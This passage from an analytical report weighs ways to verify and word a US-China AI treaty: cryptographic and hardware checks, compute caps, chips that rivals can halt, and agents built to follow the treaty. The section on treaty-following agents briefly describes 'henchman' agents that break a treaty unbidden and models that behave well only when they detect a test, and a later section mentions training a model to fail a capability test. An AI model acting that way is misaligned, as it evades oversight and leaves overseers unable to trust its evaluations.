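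*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, is the main attempt by Chinese and Western researchers to work this out together. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries and asks how to turn a broad aim into a concrete claim that the other side can check. A claim such as "no run in this data centre exceeded 10^24 FLOP" might be checkable, whereas "we train safely" is too vague.

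Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Other proposals suggest that oversight could involve inspections and interviews. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector without special tools can learn almost nothing about what a computer is computing, even in the same room.

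Cryptographic proof, which a Lawfare article explains, could fill part of that gap. B would run an agreed program on its private records and give A the result, along with evidence that the right program had processed the right data. A could then learn, without seeing the model, that a training run stayed below the cap. Some recent chips allow limited versions of this, but protecting very sensitive work would require heavy investment.

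Monitoring equipment built into data centres could reduce the need for either side to trust the other's chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes doing this with taps on the network connections between computers.

The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Shih and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The main objection is that proofs cover only the computers connected to the system. B could provide perfect evidence about every declared data centre while training a forbidden model in an undeclared building. Verification also can't stop a state from breaking the rules openly.

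### Small matched steps

If states start with small commitments and expand them together, no state risks much on the others' good faith at any one time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who each promise a large gift to charity if the other gives too. If they divide the gifts into many small payments, each can test the other's honesty while risking only a small sum.

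This approach makes it more likely that a victim can respond before the cheater's gain is final. In the earlier example, successful cheating is worth 100 more than keeping the treaty. If cheating on one small step gains only a tenth of that, and getting caught still means losing the whole arrangement, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 86 percent.

Scher and colleagues set out a hypothetical path from today's politics to their full agreement. The United States and China would begin by jointly renouncing first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and making limited declarations about their chips. Next they would exchange confidential lists of data centres and give notice of large training runs. Then they would test verification methods while negotiating the cap, and the treaty would take effect after that. In two further stages, the world would prepare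 for superintelligence and eventually build it safely.

Others propose similar first steps. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends sharing ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then exploring whether countries could accept each other's results. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an alert system that Washington and Beijing discussed in September. That system would be another small commitment.

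Wagman proposes that states agree in advance on signs that development is moving faster than safeguards, such as AI doing a sharply growing share of AI research. When those signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. That might be easier to negotiate than a permanent limit, though the parties could still disagree about whether a sign had appeared.

The main objection to starting small is that a state's good behaviour when little is at stake is weak evidence of how it would behave when it could win outright. A government could share testing methods honestly for years and then cheat on the training cap, when the required chance of success would fall from 86 percent back to 37.5 percent. The process may also be too slow. If it took four years and the trend in training efficiency continued, a 10^24 FLOP run at the end could match one 81 times larger at the start. The cap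 would then permit far more capable models than the negotiators intended.

### Chips that the other side can halt

Hardware controls would let a victim respond quickly and with little direct harm to itself. Scher and colleagues mention three versions, although their draft requires none of them. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches that let either country permanently disable the other's large clusters. Chips could instead need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or states could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty.

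Under renewable approval, a chip would run on a digitally signed permit for a limited period and stop when the permit expired. If B broke the treaty, A would withhold its signature, and B's computers would shut down without an attack on its territory. Unlike a permanent kill switch, this would fit the legal requirement that countermeasures be reversible as far as possible, because A could restore permission once B complied.

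*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that enforce the rules themselves, for example by blocking the training of a model above a set size unless it passes safety checks. The chips would accept new rules only if all parties, or a large share of them, had signed the change. A state with its own chip industry could still gradually leave by making chips without the controls, but others would have some time to react.

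A government seems unlikely to give a rival the power to switch off computers that its hospitals, banks and armed forces might depend on. If country A held this power over country B, A could use it to win a trade dispute or because it had misread the evidence. A third party might also steal the keys. Requiring several countries to agree to a shutdown would reduce these dangers but slow the response and give B's allies a chance to block it.

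These controls also don't affect existing chips. Manufacturers would need years to design and sell replacements, and the old chips would keep working in the meantime. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose periodic authorisation to make smuggled chips less useful, but acknowledge that such measures cannot provide perfect security.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments increasingly use AI agents for work that officials once did, and an agent given an illegal order will not resign or call a journalist. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that generally obey a state's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. Such agents would address the premise that governments control the people and organisations that might cheat on their behalf.

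The article also considers agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to law, which it calls "henchmen". Such an agent might break a treaty to help its government, even if nobody told it to. Other states could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and a government that had not would struggle to prove it. If all parties used treaty-following agents, each could give the others some assurance that it was complying while exposing less of its work to inspectors.

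Before acting, an agent would look for parts of its task that might breach the treaty, find the relevant provisions and reason through plausible interpretations. If the text was unclear, the agent might consult other rules of international law or the decisions of an arbitral body. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty and refuse to take it if that chance exceeded an agreed limit.

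AI systems have become fairly good at this sort of legal work. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity.

A model's explanation of its reasoning may also be unreliable. The law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify customary international law, but answered questions by searching general literature, including reports by non-profits. A model may also behave well only when it detects a test. The parties would therefore need to check that every agent still had the treaty among its instructions, which recreates the problem of verification.

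The proposal's largest gap is that it mainly covers agents deployed by states, while a private company may be doing the forbidden training. A government could extend the requirement to companies, but would then have to enforce it. Even agents that followed the treaty faithfully could interpret its wording differently. If the text didn't settle whether several rounds of training count as one, an agent in A might refuse a task that an agent in B would carry out.

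## What makes a treaty specific, and how specific an AI treaty can be

*Specificity* is how exactly a treaty defines what it requires, allows or forbids, including details such as whether several rounds of training count as one. Negotiators can make a training cap exact by stating it as a number, but the cap weakens as training methods improve unless somebody keeps lowering it.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

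*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how law-like an international arrangement is along three dimensions. *Obligation* is whether its rules legally bind states. *Precision*, or specificity, is how clearly the rules define the conduct they cover. *Delegation* is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts and agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and sometimes make new rules.

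Agreements vary in how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they delegate, and an agreement can rank high on one of these and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The original competition rules of the European Economic Community were binding but mostly imprecise, and over the years its courts and regulators turned them into a detailed body of law.

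The MIRI draft has binding duties and exact numbers, and a technical body would apply them, subject to American and Chinese vetoes. The Miotti text is also binding and partly exact, but it delegates almost no authority until its parties have negotiated the creation of an agency.

Governments can use exact wording to limit a court's power. At the 1998 Rome negotiations on a charter for the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it wanted to avoid any broad delegation. *The Concept of International Delegation* therefore notes that precision indicates a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation.

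### Exact, demanding and broad treaties

A treaty is deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done anyway, and a specific treaty need not be deep. A speed limit higher than people already drive is exact but changes nothing. Abbott and colleagues add that a vague instruction can demand more. If drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less than usual, they slow to 40.

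| | Undemanding | Demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The 1988 US-Soviet agreement to give at least 24 hours' notice of strategic missile launches | The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |
| Vague | The duty to "provide for high labor standards" in a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement | The Miotti text's ban on "other forms of highly dangerous" AI |

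How much a vague duty requires depends on who interprets it. A government that thinks no existing system is highly dangerous could sign the Miotti ban and change nothing, while a strict court might interpret the same wording broadly enough to close most of the industry.

A treaty's specificity is also separate from the breadth of its subject. The protocol on blinding laser weapons sets exact rules for a single kind of weapon, and the World Trade Organization's agreements set exact rules for much of world trade. Article VI of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty is vague about one subject, disarmament, while the Council of Europe's AI convention sets general principles for a whole technology.

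### Rules, standards and gaps

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, because the community has decided in advance which conduct is unacceptable. "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, which leaves a court to decide afterwards, on the facts of each case. A rule gives clear warning but catches some harmless drivers and misses some dangerous ones. A standard can fit the circumstances, but nobody knows exactly what it requires until someone with authority applies it.

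The founders of the European Economic Community used both specific and general prohibitions. Their treaty prohibited companies from fixing prices, which they could identify in advance as harmful. They could not anticipate every harmful agreement, so they also prohibited any agreement that distorted competition and left a court to decide what that covered.

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not settle what each side must do in every situation that might arise. All treaties are incomplete, because negotiators cannot foresee everything, and spelling out even the cases they do foresee takes time and provokes arguments. Somebody has to fill the gaps later, and Abbott and colleagues point out that where states have set up no court or agency to do it, the governments that a vague rule is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves.

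The drafters of an AI treaty could copy the European approach by banning training runs above a stated size and adding a general ban on evading the limit. Scher and colleagues do this for hardware by forbidding parties to split up their chips to escape monitoring. State B would violate a similar clause for training if its company had divided one run into several to stay under the cap. But A and B would disagree about why the company had divided the run, and somebody would have to settle the disagreement.

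The MIRI draft also uses its numerical training limits to make a vague term workable. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. If A proved that B's company had exceeded a limit without permission, A would not also have to prove what the company was trying to build, even to justify Protective Actions under Article XII. The presumption makes the draft easier to apply, but it would treat a company that only wanted a better commercial model as if it were trying to build superintelligence.

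### Three wordings of one duty

Suppose the negotiators want to prevent dangerous AI and are choosing among a duty to avoid unacceptable risk, a ban on named capabilities, and limits on computation.

A duty to "avoid unacceptable risk" has no technical loopholes and does not go out of date, because it covers every way of building a dangerous system, including methods nobody has invented yet. But each government decides which risks it will accept. If B called its new model safe and A called it reckless, inspectors might find nothing that would settle the dispute. Abbott and colleagues put wording at the bottom of their scale of precision if nobody can determine whether conduct complies with it. The Miotti text's ban on "highly dangerous" systems comes close to that, since it defines dangerous AI partly as AI that poses severe security risks.

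A ban on named capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, gives inspectors something to test. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. Testing it afterwards may be too late. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once a state has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, it may have no way to show other states that it deleted every copy. A copy consists of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which take up only about a terabyte for the top open models.

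Capability bans also have loopholes. A developer could train a model to fail the test, or argue about what the test should include. The Miotti text bans AI with human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", without listing the tasks or saying how many are enough. Capability bans go out of date slowly because they cover the ability itself, however it is produced. But new ways of prompting can improve an old model, so a company could breach the ban without any further training.

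Limits on computation are the easiest of the three to check, because inspectors can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts and measure them during it. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for runs above 10^22, and sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 for each further run once a model has finished its main training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them. The lower ceiling is meant to stop people from substantially improving those published models, which cannot be recalled.

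The limit of sixteen H100s on unmonitored clusters fits those numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their nominal speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Together the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because clusters of fewer than about a hundred chips may be quite difficult to find.

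### Loopholes in a number

Even the unit of computation needs a definition. The Miotti text counts only 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could read the text literally and claim that hardly any of its training counted. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses, or converting them to 16-bit equivalents if that gives a higher total.

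The definitions leave a larger gap for State B's repeated training of an old model. Each round could use up to 10^23 FLOP, and any round above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. But the definitions do not say that the compute from successive rounds is added together, so a company could run a hundred rounds of just under 10^22 FLOP, almost 10^24 in total, without approval. With a thousand H100s at half speed, each round would take less than six hours.

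Negotiators could close that gap by having the treaty count all the training that has gone into a model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), researchers have worked out how to define and measure such totals for the European Union's AI Act. Under such a rule, A's lawyers would have a much stronger case, though they would still need records of every round of training.

Cumulative totals would not catch everything. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier abilities from a run below a threshold:

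- Fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- Reusing parts of existing models
- Expanding an existing model
- Letting the finished model spend much more computation on each answer

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used for a model's original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 1 percent is 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is half the MIRI draft's ceiling for further training, so the draft would not ban the run, but inspectors would have to approve it. They would approve only techniques on an official whitelist, so they could block some fine-tuning methods.

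Spending more computation on answers is harder to cover because it happens during inference, when a finished model is run, rather than during training. *Beyond Training* compared existing legal thresholds and found that they all apply to training and impose no duties on inference. The MIRI draft also generally permits inference, because it assumes that existing models are not dangerous enough to need controls. If that assumption were wrong, inspectors would have to monitor far smaller sites. Barnett notes that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

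### How a compute cap ages

If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap will match a run g^t times larger today. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, since 3^3 = 27. That is about nine times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in 2025.

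To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP over those three years and lower the limit on unmonitored clusters by the same factor, from sixteen H100s to about 0.6 of one. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anybody could or should monitor them.

The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, which covered only the main phase of training. Newer estimates range from about 2 to 60. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds about 2.1, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress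 Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025, including their later training, and gets 16 or 60 depending on how it combines the data.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Estimate from | After three years, a run at the cap matches one today that is | Time until a 10^22 FLOP run matches 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 9 times larger | 6.2 years |
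| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 27 times larger | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1,000 times larger | 2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, highest figure | 216,000 times larger | 1.1 years |

The last column shows how long until a developer could match today's forbidden runs without asking for approval. On MIRI's highest estimate, that is a little over a year.

These figures are all uncertain. Researchers often do not know how much computation a model took, and they measure ability with benchmarks that developers may have trained their models to pass. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate directly from individual models and got a median of about ten, with a range from 2 to 400. It calls the method quite unreliable.

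A cap on training computation might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it outdated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains to a few innovations that help large runs more than small ones. Part of the apparent progress may therefore have come from using the same ideas in ever larger runs, and that part would stop if a treaty kept runs from growing. However, the experiments behind this finding used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolates them to 10^23. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year before its article without much growth in training computation, perhaps because of better data. Negotiators would be unwise to count on slower progress.

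Progress also comes in sudden jumps that averages hide. According to the 2024 study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another such jump could come with little warning.

### A vague ban to protect an exact one

Scher and colleagues address the ageing problem by restricting the research that causes it. Article VIII of their draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered computers, and better design and manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body would classify each activity as prohibited or controlled, and governments would have to monitor the controlled ones. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

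The exact cap therefore depends on a vague ban. Article VIII restricts training improvements that would "significantly" increase a model's capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a 20 percent saving is dramatic, but five successive savings of that size would cut the computation needed by two thirds.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version of the draft, leaves out both adverbs. It restricts any improvement in the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. That wording is easier to apply but covers much more work that is harmless. Both versions deal with the vagueness by having the research division interpret the boundaries and letting it propose changes to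 them.

Verifying a research ban is also harder than counting FLOP, and may become harder still. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. The ban is therefore most likely to work if the treaty takes effect before AI systems can.

### Keeping exact rules up to date

Negotiators can put technical details in annexes that are easier to change than the treaty itself. The MIRI draft leaves many definitions to annexes, including the precise meaning of an AI chip. It compares these annexes to the nuclear inspection arrangements that the International Atomic Energy Agency settles with each country separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for technical changes than for amendments. After attackers poisoned people in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018, the convention's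 parties used this procedure to add such agents to its lists. They agreed to the change in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning. If updating an AI treaty took as long, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would loosen its cap about twelvefold in the meantime.

The MIRI draft allows a much quicker response. The technical body would test models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of computation can now produce. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general could lower a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and any council member, initially the United States or China, could veto it.

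Scher and colleagues think the requirement for consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does protect the number, but as a cap ages, the restriction can weaken even if the number stays the same. A government that wanted more capable AI could therefore veto every reduction instead of persuading the other government to raise the cap.

The companion draft has a different council, whose fifteen members decide by majority if they cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could keep a lower threshold in place over American or Chinese objections. No single government could then block an update, but a state with a large AI industry might refuse to join on those terms.

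The treaty could instead lower the cap by a fixed factor each year unless the council votes to keep it. A veto would then preserve the reduction. But the negotiators would have to choose the factor in advance, and estimates of the true rate range from about two to sixty. If they chose ten and the true rate was three, the treaty would soon forbid training that had been harmless when they wrote it.

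Review conferences bring all the parties together, but they are slow. The MIRI draft schedules one every three years, long enough for a limit to loosen 27-fold at a rate of threefold a year, and Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may need to be shorter. The Miotti text calls for yearly reviews, but frequent meetings do not guarantee decisions. The parties to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty have never amended it, and their five-yearly conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. The Biological Weapons Convention's review conferences have mostly produced voluntary confidence-building measures. Conferences seem better suited to reconsidering a treaty's overall direction than to adjusting a number that may be out of date within months.

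### Whether exact terms can wait

Some advocates of an AI treaty argue that governments should agree on the goal first and work out the details while negotiating. Trade negotiators commonly begin this way, knowing that they want more trade but not which industries each side will insist on protecting. Governments built up the rules on nuclear weapons over decades, one treaty at a time. These advocates say that nobody needs to know the right FLOP limit yet, and that demanding one now only gives reluctant governments an excuse to delay. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) emphasises that states often prefer softer commitments.

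However, vague terms can hide disagreement about the goal itself. In Article VI of the non-proliferation treaty, the parties promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament. More than fifty years later, governments with and without nuclear weapons still dispute whether the nuclear powers have kept that promise. The Miotti text uses almost the same words for its duty to prevent an AI arms race. When members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, they left the dispute over sharing pathogen samples, and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. The agreement could not open for signature until they had settled that dispute.

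Even governments that sincerely share a goal may fail to agree on how to reach it. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both proposed to rid the world of nuclear weapons. The United States wanted international control in place before it gave up its bombs, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and neither plan succeeded. They disagreed about the order of the steps, which a statement of the goal would not have revealed.

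Delay is also riskier for AI than for trade. Barnett argues that as chips spread and methods improve, governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, perhaps without noticing when it happened. Even so, the terms of an AI treaty do not all have to be exact at the same time. Any FLOP limit chosen today would be a guess, as Scher and colleagues say of their own, and would need changing within a year or two. How to count FLOP, whether to add rounds of training together, and who may change the limit will matter whatever the number is. If the United States and China could not agree on these questions, they would probably not agree on the number either.

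## Whether specific treaties attract fewer states

Exact wording probably leads fewer states to join a treaty, but the evidence is weaker than much of the literature on international cooperation assumes. In a study of 211 environmental treaties, those with numerical targets attracted about 30 percent fewer ratifications than those without. An earlier draft of the study found a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Both versions count ratifications but don't examine which states stayed out. The absence of the United States or China would probably harm an AI treaty more than the absence of fifty small states.

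### Why exact duties might keep states out

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, collect the main reasons a government might prefer vague duties. One is that a government can decide its existing policy already meets a vague duty, while an exact duty may force it to change its laws. For example, the 1992 UN climate convention mainly requires governments to report and review what they are doing, while the 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave a group of them numerical targets for cutting emissions by a set date.

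An exact duty also leaves a government less room to respond to surprises. If its nuclear plants have to close for repairs, a government that has promised to "limit" emissions can burn more coal for a year and still claim to be complying, but one with a numerical target may be in breach. A government considering an AI cap would worry about other surprises, such as a rapid advance by a country outside the treaty.

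Specific terms make a breach easier to see, and a government caught cheating may lose the trust of future partners. If a treaty banned "highly dangerous" AI, State B could argue that almost any model was allowed, but under a numerical cap it would have to dispute the figures.

Exact terms also let people see in advance who will lose. The political scientists Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin argued in 2000 that better information about a trade agreement's effects can set off conflict over how to share them. A company that trains large models may ignore a treaty about "responsible" AI, but it can quickly work out whether a numerical cap would stop its next project.

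These burdens fall unevenly. A country where nobody trains large models could accept the cap without changing anything, while the United States and China would have to stop some of their leading companies' main work. The burdens also depend on how high the cap is, since a high enough cap would not restrict anyone.

The argument also leaves out a benefit of exact wording, which is that it binds a state's rivals as tightly as the state itself. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote long, detailed arms treaties partly because neither would rely on the other's reading of a vague one. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether exact wording deters states on balance.

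### Barrett's model of self-enforcing treaties

The best-known theoretical case for a trade-off is about how demanding a treaty is. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett started from the fact that no outside authority can make states join a treaty or stay in it. A treaty is stable only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

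A report by the FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, works through an example with ten identical countries that share a polluted resource. Each country's net benefit is

wQ − cq²/2,

where Q is the total amount of pollution that all ten remove, q is the amount that the country removes itself, w is what each unit of Q is worth to it, and c determines how fast its costs rise. The example sets w at 10 and c at 0.25.

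A country acting alone removes 40 units of pollution, because removing one more would cost it more than the 10 it would gain. Treaty members also count the benefit to each other, so each removes 80 units if there are two members, 120 if there are three, and so on. Countries outside the treaty still remove 40.

| Members | Each member removes | Each member's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit | Total for all ten |
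|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The treaty is stable with three members. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but gets 6,200 by staying out, because it benefits from the cleaner resource without helping to clean it up. A member that left would get 4,600, the same as if it stayed. The three-member treaty achieves only about 12 percent of the improvement that full cooperation would bring.

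With this formula, a stable treaty has three members even if a hundred countries share the resource. With other formulas, it can have any number of members from none to all, but membership is large only when the treaty improves little on what countries would do alone. If one member leaves a large treaty, the rest have reason to reduce their own efforts only slightly, which is too small a punishment to deter free riding.

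Barrett also analysed a repeated game in which members cannot use threats they would want to drop after someone cheated. In one example the FAO gives, reducing the unit cost of removing pollution from 0.99 to 0.65 raises the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation from 67 to 102. But it also cuts their gains from cooperating by more than half, because at the lower cost they would remove more pollution without a treaty.

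A less demanding treaty is easier to hold together. Suppose all ten countries in the first example promised to remove 80 units each instead of 400. Together they would gain 72,000, more than with the stable three-member treaty. A country that left would be 200 better off, and the other nine could cancel that gain by reducing their combined removal from 720 units to 700. If all ten had promised 400, a country that left would be 16,200 better off, and the others would have to reduce their combined removal from 3,600 units to 1,980 to cancel the gain.

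Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, showed that states can often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a narrow and deep one if the model's assumptions about rationality are relaxed somewhat. The broad treaty may not last as long, according to *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*. Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, asked whether 195 states were able to agree on the Paris climate accord only because it required very little of them.

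Every duty in the ten-country example is an exact number, so the example cannot show that exact treaties attract fewer states. It supports that conclusion only if exact treaties also tend to be more demanding. The example's pessimistic result also applies mainly to problems with many contributors. If two countries do most of the restricted training and one leaves the treaty, the other would be badly hurt and have reason to respond strongly.

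### When every member must follow the same rule

Suppose eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, choose one limit for all members by majority vote. If all eleven join, the sixth state's preferred limit wins. If only the five most willing join, the third state's wins, and the treaty is stricter. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, took this example from a model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom and showed that its trade-off between broad membership and strict limits arises because every member has to adopt the same policy.

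In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate limit for each. The treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. Otherwise bargaining continues, possibly with a different proposer. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth, more reluctant state would emit 2.

| | Proposer emits | Three other willing states emit | Reluctant state emits | Total |
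|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 each | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 each | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with the reluctant state | 0.51 | 0.11 each | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant state makes the treaty deeper as well as broader. The other states benefit from the reluctant state's cut and become willing to accept stricter limits themselves, so the proposer asks for them.

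But the reluctant state would be better off staying outside and emitting 2 units while the other four cooperate. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that the treaty fails if any invited state refuses. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. Real treaties usually take effect even if some invited states stay out, so the free riding in Barrett's model remains a problem even if each state can have its own limit.

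Gilligan's historical examples fit the model fairly well. GATT members set different tariffs, and the founders did not exclude protectionist countries such as India to keep the agreement strict. European monetary union, however, requires a single monetary policy, and governments discussed going ahead without the more reluctant countries.

A treaty can set exact limits that differ by country, as the Kyoto Protocol did. The proposed AI cap is both exact and uniform. Negotiators could allow states different numbers of chips, but different limits on the largest training run would be harder to justify. Pollution adds up across countries, so one country can offset another's by cutting more. But if a single superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, restraint in ten countries would not offset a generous limit in the eleventh. Gilligan's way of avoiding the trade-off therefore works less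 well for the central duty of an AI treaty than for pollution.

### Evidence from 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on global environmental treaties and protocols open to every state. They counted how many states had ratified each one by 2006, and the totals ranged from 1 to 180. They then read the texts and recorded whether each contained certain provisions.

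A treaty counted as specific if it set numerical targets or standards. The researchers had tried finer scales, but most of the treaties did not fit them and the coding became unreliable. The yes-or-no measure classes the Kyoto Protocol as specific and the climate convention as not specific, as one would expect. It also classes the whaling convention and the convention to combat desertification as specific. The measure does not distinguish strict targets from lax ones, so it does not fully separate specificity from depth.

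The statistical model is a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more widely than chance alone would produce. It estimates the expected number of ratifications as

years open for ratification × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where each x is 1 if the treaty has a given feature and 0 if it does not. Including the years allows for the longer time that older treaties have had to collect members. The coefficient for numerical targets is −0.356. Since e^−0.356 is 0.70, a treaty with such targets has 30 percent fewer expected ratifications than an otherwise similar treaty without them. The model also controls for the treaty's subject.

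The last column of the table gives 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
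| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |
| An existing secretariat | −16% | −40% to +19% |
| Protects a global public good | −45% | −60% to −25% |

Numerical targets seem to reduce membership, although the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to nearly half. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that states do not appear to avoid treaties with monitoring and enforcement provisions, but their estimates do not rule out a loss of about a fifth of ratifications. They also concede that most of the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may be nominal. A government that accepts yearly reporting on its fisheries might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

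The very large effect of assistance for developing countries probably has more than one cause. Money and technology make it cheaper for a poor country to comply, and the effect is stronger among the poorest countries. But negotiators are more likely to offer assistance when they need nearly every country to join.

The effect of a separate secretariat surprised the researchers, who had expected its help and advice to attract members. They suggest that negotiators tend to create new secretariats for more ambitious treaties, which would put some states off even without a new secretariat.

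### Why dispute settlement might attract members

Treaties with dispute settlement had about 29 percent more ratifications, though governments might be expected to avoid a treaty that lets outsiders judge them. Bernauer and colleagues suggest that such procedures give members reliable information, clarify ambiguous terms and help them distinguish real violations from mistaken accusations. Such a procedure would be useful to State B if its explanation of the undeclared building were true.

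The effect varied with the kind of procedure. Treaties that referred disputes to an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice, had significantly more ratifications. Treaties that directed the parties to find their own solution also had more, but that difference could have been due to chance. Elaborate procedures within the treaty, such as a special tribunal, had no significant effect.

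This does not show that states welcome compulsory judgment, because a clause that mentions the court need not oblige anyone to appear before it. The climate convention, for instance, lets each party decide whether to accept the court's jurisdiction. The researchers describe the procedures that attracted members as presumably the weaker ones. Treaties that expect many and varied members may also need such a clause more, in which case large membership would explain the clause as much as the reverse.

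### An earlier draft with a different result

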